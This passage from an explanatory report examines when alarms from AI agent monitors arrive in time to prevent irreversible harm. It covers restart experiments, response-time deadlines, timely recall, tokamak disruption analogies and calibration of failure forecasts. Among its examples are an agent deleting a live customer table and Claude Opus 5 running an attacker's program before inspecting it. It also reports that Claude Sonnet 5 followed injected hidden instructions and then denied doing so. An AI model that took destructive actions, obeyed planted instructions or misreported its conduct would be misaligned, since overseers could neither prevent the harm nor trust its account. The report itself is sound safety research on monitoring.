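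The first estimate of the benefit used existing runs. On the affected tasks, restarting at the restart point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, and waiting for the point of no return raised it to 0.53. Restarting where a judge had marked a mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. The judges' labels often came late on failing runs, and the judges also marked mistakes in successful runs, which a restart would throw away. However, the comparison favours the measured points because it assumes that a controller using them never restarts a run that was going to succeed, an advantage no live alarm has.

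The researchers then restarted the agent eight times for each of the 30 runs. The 240 new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45%. The estimated success rate for continuing was 26%.

The 39% combines two groups of runs. For 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Restarting there is the same as continuing, so any predicted benefit must be noise. The published results for the individual runs are consistent with this, since 27 of 104 restarts succeeded (26%), against an average estimate of 27% for continuing. For the other 17 runs, 66 of 136 restarts succeeded (49%), against an estimated 25% for continuing. The gain from abandoning a run that had started to go wrong was therefore about twice the gain across all 30 runs, at least for this agent.

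These restarts began with a clean copy of the code. In the customer-records run, restarting after step 8 would give the agent another chance at the task, but the live table would still be missing.

### Two measurements of "too late"

Annotation takes fewer resources than restarting and works on any complete log, including logs of runs that nobody could repeat. However, annotators know how the run ended and see only that outcome. Restarting replaces their judgment with an experiment, but each curve took 331 restarts on average, or about 276 without the extra ones that tested the judges' labels, which is far too many for a live alarm.

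It also requires an environment that researchers can rebuild exactly. Shen and colleagues did this for 70 of 94 runs, and most of the others failed because a command printed something different the second time, such as a random value. A company couldn't do this with its live customer database, where each restart would risk deleting the table again.

The results also depend on the agent and its step budget. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, the median gap between the largest drop and the point of no return was 19 steps instead of six. The main agent ran out of steps in 31% of restarts, so some runs were lost partly because too few steps remained. When the researchers gave ten runs the full 100 steps at every restart, the largest drop moved later in four of them.

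The gap between the annotators' one-step window and the other study's six-step window may not come from annotator error, because the studies used different agents, tasks and definitions, and neither applied both methods to the same runs. Annotators plausibly mark lock-in too early, for the reason given above, but a direct comparison would have to show it.

### Past rescue by whom?

Both studies describe an agent that carries on without help. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024), a paper on planning under uncertainty, separates two kinds of dead end. A state is a dead end *for a policy* if that way of choosing actions can never reach the goal from there, and a dead end outright if no policy can. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses the stronger sense for patients whose bad outcome is unavoidable whatever treatment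 they receive. Lock-in and the point of no return are at most evidence of a dead end for the agent's own policy.

Whether a failing run can still be rescued can depend on which responses are available. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of failing runs by simulated robot arms at regular checkpoints and tried different responses from each one. They counted a checkpoint as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at 50% or more. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had a recoverable checkpoint when the robot just continued. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a short scripted manoeuvre, in which the arm pauses, may release its grip and pulls back before trying again. The manoeuvre made things worse in some other settings.

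For a software agent, a person might respond to the alarm by pointing out the mistaken assumption. Someone could have told the website-building agent at step 10, four steps after lock-in, that it was in the wrong directory, and this might well have saved the run. Neither study of coding agents tested this kind of help. If it works, the deadline for saving a task is later than the point of no return suggests, and it depends on who receives the alarm and what they can do.

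## Does a warning after the irreversible step count as a catch?

No alarm can prevent something that has already happened, so a warning after an irreversible step doesn't count as a catch for that step. A warning shortly before the step may not count either, because someone or something still has to stop the agent. Let $a$ be the time of the alarm, $r$ the response time from the alarm until the agent actually stops, and $L$ the last moment at which anyone can stop the action. The alarm is *timely* if

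$$a + r \le L.$$

The deadline is therefore $L - r$. A slower response makes the deadline earlier, even with the same detector and action. The time a detector needs to compute its score counts towards $a$, since there is no alarm until it has finished.

### The same detector with three responses

Suppose the customer-records agent proposes an action every ten seconds and the application normally runs each one immediately. The clock starts when the agent proposes step 7, so it proposes the deletion at 10 seconds, and $L$ is also 10 seconds. A detector takes three seconds to score each proposal.

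If the detector works as a blocking check, the application holds any deletion until the score is ready. With a threshold of 0.57, uncertainty first crosses it at the deletion itself (step 8), with a score of 0.58. The alarm comes at 13 seconds, but the application is still holding the call, so $L$ is also later and the table survives. A blocking check therefore doesn't need to raise an alarm at an earlier step. It only has to finish before any time limit after which the application runs the call anyway.

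A parallel monitor reads the same proposals, but the application doesn't wait for it. If stopping the agent takes one second, an alarm about the deletion comes at 13 seconds and stops the agent at 14, four seconds too late. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags step 7 instead, raising the alarm at 3 seconds and stopping the agent at 4, well before the deletion. This monitor needs to flag a step about one before the deletion to stop the agent in time.

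Whether the agent waits for a decision matters more than whether a person or a program makes it. A human reviewer who takes two minutes to react would stop the agent at 123 seconds, even with the lower threshold. For that reviewer to act in time, the alarm would have to come more than 12 steps before the deletion. Only seven steps come before it, so no alarm in this run could be timely. But if the application pauses the agent until the reviewer answers, and the pause takes effect before the deletion, the two minutes only delay the run.

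*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a general limit on systems that detect an event and then react. Some catastrophic events take no time at all, so there is nothing to interrupt. If such events happen at an average rate $\Lambda_c$, the chance of at least one during a period $T$ is

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda_c T},$$

whatever the number of monitors, their thresholds or their powers to intervene. At a rate of one per thousand hours, that is about 9.5% over 100 hours. The only way to reduce the chance is to reduce the rate, which the paper does by taking the action out of the agent's reach. A blocking check arguably does the same for one action at a time, as long as it judges the proposal correctly.

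### An inspection that couldn't stop anything

An agent can also inspect its own actions too late. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finance, consulting and legal tasks in shared workspaces where an attacker had planted harmful content. In one task, the user asked Claude Opus 5 to run a prepared helper program that was actually the attacker's. Opus 5 sent two tool calls in the same message, one to run the program and one to take it apart to see what it did.

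The inspection showed that the program wasn't a calculation script, and Opus 5 called the result alarming. But both calls had already returned, and the benchmark's checker confirmed that the program had downloaded and run a remote script. As Yang and colleagues point out, an inspection protects the user only if its result can determine whether the program runs. Opus 5 could have protected the user by sending the inspection first and waiting for the result.

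In another task, Claude Sonnet 5 ran a program at message 9, read its source at message 24, and warned about hidden instructions at message 28. In its final answer, the model denied having followed them, although the mailbox contained the forwarded email. Someone searching the logs for warnings would count both models as having detected the attack.

### Recall and timely recall

In an invented example, 100 harmful runs each contain one irreversible step. The alarm comes before that step in 40 runs and after it in 35, and the other 25 runs have no alarm. Recall counts an alarm at any time, so it is 75%. *Timely recall* is the share of all harmful runs that receive an alarm before the deadline. If the agent stops as soon as the alarm is raised, the deadline is the irreversible step itself, and timely recall is 40%.

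Now suppose that stopping the agent takes two steps, and that 12 of the 40 early alarms come less than two steps before the irreversible action. Those 12 alarms come before the harm but too late to stop the agent.

| | Agent stops at once | Response takes two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Timely alarms | 40 | 28 |
| Late alarms | 35 | 47 |
| No alarm | 25 | 25 |
| **Recall** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Timely recall** | **40%** | **28%** |

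Either a better detector or a faster response could improve the last figure. A faster response would recover up to 12 runs without any change to the signal.

The score also depends on the denominator. If each alarm stops the agent immediately, 40 of the 75 alarms are timely, or 53%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use this kind of measure for robot monitors, counting only failures that received an alarm and had an identifiable last point of recovery. The measure shows how well a monitor times the alarms it raises, but a monitor that flagged only two of the 100 runs, both in time, would score 100% with a timely recall of 2%.

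Timely recall can also be gamed, because raising an alarm at the first step of every run would score 100%. The score means little without the false-alarm rate.

### How fusion research counts late alarms

Fusion researchers have dealt with this problem for years. A tokamak is a fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Sometimes the plasma abruptly loses its energy, and this *disruption* can damage the machine. A mitigation system can limit the damage, for example by injecting a large amount of gas, but it needs several milliseconds to act. Researchers call an alarm that leaves less time than that *tardy* and usually count it as a miss.

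Ferreira (2018), in *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research*, counted an alarm as timely only if it came at least 30 milliseconds before the disruption, the minimum time needed for mitigation at the JET tokamak in Britain. The published results work out to a timely recall of about 72% and a false-alarm rate of about 12% with one pair of thresholds, and about 28% and 3% with the strictest pair.

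*Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (Ai, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the rule can change a result. Every disruption in its test on China's EAST tokamak set off an alarm at some point, so ordinary recall would have been 100%. But the alarm was late for 12.35% of the disruptions and came at the very start of the discharge for another 1.76%. The researchers counted both groups as misses, so only 85.88% of the disruptions counted as caught.

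Ai and colleagues kept the 20-millisecond minimum in that test so that they could compare their results with earlier work, although EAST's mitigation system needs only about 10 milliseconds. They note that the shorter minimum would have given better results. In the disruptions with tardy alarms, the warning signs lasted less than 20 milliseconds, so even a detector that read them more accurately would have missed the deadline. The researchers recommend a faster mitigation system instead.

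Some studies also reject alarms that come too early. *Using LSTM for the Prediction of Disruption in ADITYA Tokamak* (2020) counts an alarm as a success only if it comes between 20 and about 8 milliseconds before the disruption. A later alarm is a miss. An alarm between 40 and 20 milliseconds before the disruption is premature, and one more than 40 milliseconds before, when the measurements show almost no sign of trouble, is false. *Cross-Tokamak Deployment Study of Plasma Disruption Predictors Based on Convolutional Autoencoder* (2023) also counts late alarms as misses, and reports a separate premature-alarm rate of about 3.6%.

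An alarm 30 milliseconds before a disruption would be premature on ADITYA, comfortably in time for the EAST study, and only just in time at JET. It would be late under the 40-millisecond minimum in a more recent study. Readers can compare two timely-recall figures only if they know the response time used for each.

### Ranking at the deadline

*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) takes a figure of 40 milliseconds from the minimum activation time of the mitigation system for ITER, a large tokamak under construction in France, and applies it to data from three existing machines. Its main methodological point is that an alarm can fail in two separate ways. The risk score may not distinguish dangerous discharges from safe ones in time, or the score may be good but the threshold bad.

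To test the score alone, they use *Deadline AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged discharges that end in a disruption, and the area averages it over all levels of recall. A normal discharge gets the highest score it reached at any time, but a disruptive one gets the highest score it reached by the deadline. A disruptive discharge that scores 0.4 by the deadline and 0.9 afterwards therefore counts as 0.4. The researchers prefer this measure to AUROC because disruptions are the minority, at 14.5% of discharges in the database for the American tokamak DIII-D. A random ranking of those discharges would have an AUPRC of about 0.145.

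The same cutoff works for AUROC. In the earlier example with three failed runs and four successful ones, 10 of the 12 pairs were ranked correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. If the failed run that scored 0.9 had reached only 0.25 by the deadline, it would outrank two successful runs instead of four, and AUROC would fall to 8 of 12, or 0.67.

Koshizuka and Yaguchi fix the alarm threshold in advance on separate data, aiming for an alarm on about 1% of normal discharges. *Deadline Recall* is the share of disruptions with an alarm at least 40 milliseconds ahead. Only one alarm per disruption can count as correct, and late alarms, repeated alarms and alarms on normal discharges count as false. An early alarm carries no penalty if the discharge ends in a disruption. *Deadline F1* combines recall and precision in one figure, and the researchers also report the number of false alarms per 24 hours of normal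 operation.

The two tests can give very different results. When the researchers trained their best method on DIII-D with three different random seeds, Deadline AUPRC stayed between 0.77 and 0.87, but Deadline F1 was 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. The ranking was fairly good each time, while the alarm ranged from nearly useless to decent, partly because fewer than 1,200 discharges were available for setting the threshold. An agent developer with a few hundred runs, very few of them real disasters, would probably have the same trouble.

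The best detector can also depend on the response time. Here are the Deadline AUPRC figures on DIII-D for two methods. One trains on labels that rise gradually as a disruption approaches, and the other is a survival model, which estimates the time left before a disruption.

| Required warning | Gradual labels | Survival model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 40 ms | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 100 ms | 0.50 | 0.63 |
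| 300 ms | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The method with gradual labels works better when the response is fast, but the survival model is better for slow responses. The comparison isn't quite fair at the longer deadlines, because the researchers chose each method's settings for a 40-millisecond deadline and the gradual labels reached back only 120 milliseconds. Still, it seems right to decide on the response before choosing the detector.

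In fusion, unlike in software, an alarm can come too late to avoid a disruption but still early enough to soften it. A warning of 40 milliseconds usually gives enough time to soften a disruption, but avoiding one, for instance by ramping the plasma down, takes much longer.

### StepSafe and the last preventable step

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, apply a similar rule to AI agents. Their monitor reads the run so far and the next proposed action, then chooses to let the action continue, ask for clarification, or stop it. They mark three steps in each harmful run:

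- The *signal* $s$ is the first step at which the risk is visible.
- The *boundary* $b$ is the step that violates the policy.
- The *last preventable step* $h$ is the last one at which intervening still prevents the harm.

In an invented example, an agent looks up an outside address for a confidential payroll file at step 4 ($s = 4$), attaches the file to a draft at step 6 ($b = 6$), and sends it at step 7 ($h = 7$). During training, the monitor's reward depends on the stage of the run.

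| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before $s$, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From $s$ until just before $b$ | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At $b$, if $h$ comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between $b$ and $h$ | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At $h$ | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking is the best choice while a question can still help, but at the last preventable step only a stop earns a reward. The monitor earns nothing after step $h$. Under its instructions, a stop after execution is an incident report and gets no credit for prevention.

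Gu and colleagues tested their monitors and others on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. They published the share of unsafe runs with no intervention by $h$, and timely recall is one minus that share. The recall and false-alarm figures below also follow from their published scores.

| Monitor | Recall | Timely recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% | 82.0% | 17.5% |
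| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 77.8% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 79.6% | 78.3% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 73.0% | 72.4% | 20.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 96.1% | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.7% | 24.4% | 51.3% |

ShieldAgent has the highest timely recall but flags about two thirds of the safe runs. Qwen3Guard, a general filter for harmful text, flags 43.7% of the unsafe runs, but only 24.4% in time.

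For most of the other monitors, the two kinds of recall are almost the same, possibly in part because these monitors judge actions before execution, so even an alarm about the harmful action itself is timely. The smaller StepSafe model first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one action earlier in 29.4%, and two or more actions earlier in 19.5%. In the other 21.3%, it intervened too late or never. A rule that required an alarm at least one step before the last preventable one would have counted nearly 30% of the runs as failures, although a blocking check would have prevented the harm in them.

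The close agreement between timely recall and ordinary recall could also come from the labels. A language model chose the three steps after reading the whole run, and a second model checked them. Gu and colleagues argue that if the first model had marked the harm too early, timely recall would have fallen well below ordinary recall. That is a reasonable test for early labels, but late labels would also make the two figures agree. Sonnet 5's timely recall is higher than its ordinary recall, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same runs. The researchers probably left runs with doubtful labels out of the timing measures.

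The figures also depend on an immediate response to each warning. The researchers replayed finished logs, where a stop ends the replay at once, so a monitor running in parallel with a live agent would do worse.

### Alarms before there is anything to see

If late alarms get no credit, a developer may be tempted to make the detector fire as early as possible. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and He, 2026) describes a guardrail that fired too early by accident. It compared code with 847 patterns and flagged 86% of the runs in which a coding agent went rogue, but more than three quarters of its alerts came on harmless code before any violation.

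The *Early Intervention Rate* is the share of detected rogue runs in which the alert comes within a fixed number of steps after the agent first diverges. The guardrail scored 0.23, no better than the 0.24 expected from random timing. This measure helps expose lucky alarms, but it doesn't use the irreversible action as a deadline. If an agent diverges at step 5 and deletes a database at step 6, an alert at step 7 could still count as early.

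*The Agent Knew* (2026) proves that some early alarms can be right only by luck. Take two versions of a run that differ in one fact, such as whether the table is live or a copy, and let $t_R$ be the step at which the agent's observations first reveal it. Before $t_R$, everything the agent has read and done is the same in both versions, apart from chance. Any monitor that reads only the agent's context or internal activations must therefore fire equally often in both before that step, so its AUROC for telling them apart is exactly 0.5.

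If nothing reveals that the table is live until the deletion returns a row count, no score computed from the run so far can catch the mistake in time. A blocking check can catch it only if it looks up the missing fact, for instance by querying the database to identify the table.

I am wary of reading the proof as a case against early uncertainty alarms, because an agent that hasn't checked which table it has open should perhaps pause in both versions.

 

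A pause does little harm there, and it raises the right question. But the alarm can't show which of the two runs is harmful.

### What a late alarm can still do

There is a good case for giving late alarms some credit. An agent that has deleted one table may be about to delete another, and when an agent erases thousands of files one by one, an alarm halfway through is late for half of them and timely for the rest. A late alarm also tells the owner to start a recovery while it is still possible. (An alarm within an undo window isn't late at all, because $L$ is the end of the window.)

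*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system built around this idea. The system checks for harm after each step. If it finds any, it has the agent contain the damage, restore a safe state and abandon the task. It then writes a rule that blocks similar plans in later runs. For example, if the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, the system has it delete the copy and look for others.

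The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 agents that wrote code, handled objects in a simulated environment or used a browser. AIR succeeded more than 90% of the time at each of detection, repair and preventing repeats, and it raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. The researchers had written the detection rules by hand for the known risk categories, which probably helped.

The repair figure leaves out damage that nobody could repair. In the coding tests, Xiao and colleagues marked repair as not applicable in 18 of the 25 risk categories, including deleting sensitive files and posting sensitive files online. AIR detected all eight deletions and wrote a working rule after each one, but the files stayed deleted. It did repair all 14 incidents involving copied files.

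Speed matters for containment too. With the coding agent, AIR took about 7 seconds on average to recognize an incident and another 11 to respond. With the browser agent, it took about 12 seconds to recognize one and another 26 to respond. The check runs inside the agent's loop and the next action has to wait for it, so it comes in time for that action even though it is too late for the one just taken.

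These benefits are real, but timely recall would be hard to interpret if it included them, so it is clearer to score prevention and containment separately. Of the 100 invented runs with a two-step response, 28 had a timely alarm. If responders limited the damage in 18 of the other 72, timely recall is 28% and the containment rate is 25%. Counting both groups together as 46% would treat a saved database and a partly restored one as the same outcome. Even the 28% doesn't measure whether the agent does the right thing after the warning.

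### One deadline for each irreversible step

The customer-records run has two irreversible steps, so one label for the whole run isn't enough. StepSafe's labeling instructions place the harm at the earliest action that irreversibly causes it, which here is the deletion at step 8. An alarm at step 9 would get no credit, even though it could still stop the emails from going out.

Applying the timeliness rule to each irreversible step separately solves the problem. If the response to an alarm at step $a$ takes $r$ steps, it stops the agent just before it carries out step $a + r$. A blocking check has $r = 0$. As before, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 raise the alarm at steps 7 and 9, respectively.

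| Response time | Alarm at step 7 prevents | Alarm at step 9 prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | Deletion and emails | Emails only |
| 1 step | Deletion and emails | Nothing |
| 2 steps | Emails only | Nothing |

The alarm at step 9 prevents one of the two harms if the check is blocking. If the response takes one step or more, that alarm prevents neither. The alarm at step 7 saves the table if the response takes one step, but not if it takes two.

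Counting the two harms equally is a simplification, since losing the only copy of a customer database is probably worse than sending some mistaken emails. A company could weight each step by its likely harm, but it would still need to list the deadlines separately, because an alarm that comes in time to stop the emails can be too late to save the database.

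## What changes between scoring steps and scoring whole runs?

A detector's score depends on whether researchers score each step, each whole run, or each harmful event together with the alarms before it. The same alarms can look good under one of these methods and useless under another.

*Step scoring* compares the signal at each step with a label for that step, such as whether the action was a mistake. *Trajectory scoring* gives each run a single score, often its highest uncertainty, and compares it with how the run ended. *Event scoring* checks whether an alarm came before the deadline for a harmful event, such as a deletion. Timely recall is an event score if each harmful run has one irreversible step.

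### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose detectors A and B score every step of the same six runs, which are eight steps long. In the three harmful runs, the agent does something irreversible at step 5. Stopping the agent takes one step, so an alarm has to come by step 4. A and B have the same highest score in each run, but sometimes at different steps.

| Run | Highest score | Step where A reaches it | Step where B reaches it |
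|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 7 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Safe 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Safe 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Safe 3 | 0.2 | 6 | 6 |

The harmful run has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.89. With a threshold of 0.7, both flag two of the three harmful runs and none of the safe ones. In each flagged run, the signal crosses the threshold only at its highest point. Detector A raises both alarms in time, while detector B raises both after the damage. Scoring each run by its highest value gives the two detectors the same results, but timely recall is 67% for A and 0% for B.

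Step scoring keeps the timing but gives long runs more weight because they have more steps. Four other harmful runs illustrate this. In one, which lasts 40 steps, the agent makes its error at step 5 and deletes a table at step 10, and the signal stays above the threshold from step 11 to the end. The other three last six steps each, with an error at step 3, a deletion at step 5 and no alarm. If every step from the error onwards counts as bad, the long run has 36 bad steps and the three short runs have 12 in total.

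| Unit | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bad steps | 30 of 48 | 63% |
| Harmful runs | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Deletions, with an alarm in time | 0 of 4 | 0% |

The 63% comes from one late warning that step scoring counts 30 times. Step scoring can overcount false alarms too. If the signal stays above the threshold for 30 steps of a healthy run, step scoring records 30 false alarms, although the alarm might interrupt the owner only once.

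Event scoring avoids this by counting at most one catch per event, but it needs another unit for false alarms because a safe run has no events to count. One false alarm per run may be tolerable if runs last 1,000 steps but too many if they last five. The evaluator also has to decide how far apart two alarms must be to count as separate interruptions.

### How hard is it to name the exact step?

A stricter kind of step scoring requires a detector to name the one step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on real-world questions. The correct answer is the earliest error that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

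Even people find it difficult to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own. Language models did much worse, with best results of 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the right agent gives little information about when the error happened, because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also notes that the two accuracies don't necessarily rise together.

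Newer methods are considerably better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model trace how later steps used earlier results before it chooses the decisive error, and reached 52.7%. Long runs are still hard. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% with Claude Opus 5 on the part of Who&When with runs of at most ten steps, but 29.3% on the part with runs of up to 130 steps.

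The ranking of methods also depends on how close an answer has to be. Deng and colleagues tested eight methods, including these four, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Method | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole log at once | 14.7% | 46.2% | 72.8% |
| Judge one step at a time | 22.3% | 41.8% | 60.9% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 34.8% | 46.7% | 64.7% |
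| DeFA | 48.9% | 55.4% | 69.0% |

Judging the whole log at once is the worst of all eight methods under exact matching and the best within three steps.

Neither rule suits an alarm, because an alarm has to come before the irreversible action to prevent it. In the customer-records run, an alarm at step 7 can still save the table, but it counts as a miss even with a tolerance of three steps, because the labeled mistake is at step 3. If the evaluator had labeled the deletion at step 8 instead, an alarm at step 9 would be too late but would count as correct with a tolerance of one step.

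A detector can also score well here without being useful. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that the rule of always picking the last step was right 67–96% of the time in their tests. In most of the customer-service failures they studied, the agent gave up and no single step made the goal unreachable, so by convention the label went at the point where it gave up, near the end. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66 of 596 failures, and on failures of that kind the rule did about as well as chance. An alarm that always came at the last step would match most of the labels but leave no time to respond.

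One remedy is to plant the error. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew which step contained the decisive error. Deng and colleagues identified that exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 runs. But with the same model, judging the whole log at once scored 69.7% on Who&When Pro and 17.9% on the original Who&When. A better method can't explain most of that difference, and I suspect planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones.

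### Twenty chances to raise a false alarm

Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each time it checks a healthy run. If it checks 20 steps and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A false-alarm rate of 5% per step becomes 64% for a 20-step run and 92% for a 50-step run. To keep the rate for a 20-step run at 5%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per step.

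Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the true figure for most detectors is probably below 64%. A threshold that assumes independence would therefore be stricter than necessary. How much stricter depends on the detector and on the length of the runs, which nobody knows in advance.

### E-valuator's test

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by setting the threshold for the whole run. It works with any *verifier*, a model that scores the agent's progress after each step. The method starts by assuming that the run will succeed and accumulates evidence against that assumption.

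The evidence at step $t$ is a ratio,

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \ldots, S_t)},$$

where $S_1, \ldots, S_t$ are the verifier's scores so far, $p_0$ is their probability density in failed runs and $p_1$ is their density in successful ones. A ratio of 3 means that these scores are three times as likely in a run that fails.

The two densities are unknown, so the researchers estimate their ratio with a simple classifier trained on finished runs. If 60% of those runs succeeded and the classifier puts the current run's chance of success at 30%, the ratio is (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5. The second factor corrects for the success rate in the training runs.

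They then set the threshold using a separate group of finished runs:

1. They keep only the successful runs and find the highest ratio that each one reached.
2. They sort these maximums and choose one near the top as the threshold.
3. In a new run, the alarm comes the first time the ratio exceeds the threshold.

The threshold is based on the maximum over each run, so it already accounts for every check in that run. The user chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the false-alarm rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the calibration runs were misleading. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than a share $\alpha$ of successful runs will set off an alarm. If both are 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful calibration runs, and with fewer it never raises an alarm. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest of their maximums, and with 100 it is the second highest.

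If the ratio were exact, the threshold would not need calibration. In a successful run, the ratio would behave like a gambler's money in a fair game that starts with one dollar. At most one gambler in 20 ever reaches 20 dollars, so an alarm set at a ratio of 20 would go off in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they lasted. With estimated ratios, alarms set this way went off in a larger share of successful runs than the chosen limit on some test datasets.

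The guarantee holds only if new successful runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so a new model or a different mix of tasks can void it. It doesn't limit missed failures or ensure that an alarm comes before any deadline. It also depends on what "successful" means. If an agent passes its test but destroys a file, a correct warning about the file counts as a false alarm, unless the labels describe harm instead of task success.

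On HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, E-valuator flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones with the limit on false alarms set at 40%. Raising an alarm whenever the verifier's estimate of success fell below 40% caught slightly more failures (84%) but flagged 60% of successful runs. On mathematics problems with a 30% limit, E-valuator detected failures after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. These limits are very loose for an agent that people rely on, and the tasks had no irreversible actions. The average also counts steps from the start of a run, so it can't show how many alarms would have come in time.

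### Calibrated steps and miscalibrated runs

Such a test is still needed when the confidence score is well *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, the agent succeeds in 80% of the cases where the score gives it an 80% chance. Calibration doesn't control false alarms, as Sadhuka and colleagues show with an example that works out as follows for 100,000 runs.

| Stated chance of success | Runs | Successful runs |
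|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99,000 | 495 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 |

The score is perfectly calibrated, but an alarm on every run with a stated chance of 1% or less would flag 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. Lin and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent must succeed at two steps, and one fair coin flip determines both results. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two gives the run a 25% chance of success. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed only on heads, and zero if the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails.

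For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Multiplication is right only when $\rho$ is zero, and step confidences contain no information about $\rho$.

The correlation isn't zero in practice. Lin and colleagues ran agents on ALFWorld, a simulated household where a program can check whether each step moved the agent further from its goal. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them without a wrong step, but the true figure was 62%. Errors tended to cluster in the same runs, so more runs had none.

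Overconfidence instead makes the product too high. If an agent is 95% confident at each of ten independent steps but right only 85% of the time, the product is about 60%, while the true chance of getting all ten steps right is about 20%. When Lin and colleagues multiplied stated confidences over chains of four questions, calibration errors of 0.16–0.20 per step grew to 0.36–0.53 for the chain.

The coin example depends on judging each step by its local goal. If a step counted as a success only when the run could still succeed afterwards, the second version of the example would no longer arise. But a live monitor can't observe whether the run can still succeed, and estimating that is much the same problem as estimating the run's chance of success directly.

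### Late overconfidence

A better target is therefore a forecast for the whole run, updated as it proceeds. Lin and colleagues score such forecasts with *Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error*, or TC-ECE. They record the forecast at each checkpoint (here, every step), pair it with the run's final result, and group similar forecasts into bins:

$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{r}_m\right|.$$

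Of the $n$ checkpoints in total, bin $m$ contains $n_m$. Their average forecast is $\bar{r}_m$, and $\bar{y}_m$ is the share that belong to successful runs. A score of zero is perfect. A run of 50 steps counts ten times as much as a run of five, so the researchers also report a version that weights every run equally.

Pooling all checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 70% chance of success. It succeeds from 90% of 100 early checkpoints and from 50% of 100 late ones. Across all 200, it succeeds from 70%, so TC-ECE is zero, even though the forecast is 20 percentage points too low early and 20 too high late.

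Something similar happened when a Qwen2.5-32B agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps each. TC-ECE was 0.125, but the forecast was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with other agents. The table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Agent and task | Early steps | Late steps |
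|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

The late figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from only 13 checkpoints. All four agents became more overconfident as runs went on. This is bad for alarms, because an agent late in a failing run would still report a good chance of success.

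This is partly because easy runs end early. In the first HotpotQA test, 77% of the runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 2 of the 15 that reached the sixth step. Reaching the sixth step is itself a bad sign, and the agent's forecasts didn't fall enough to reflect it.
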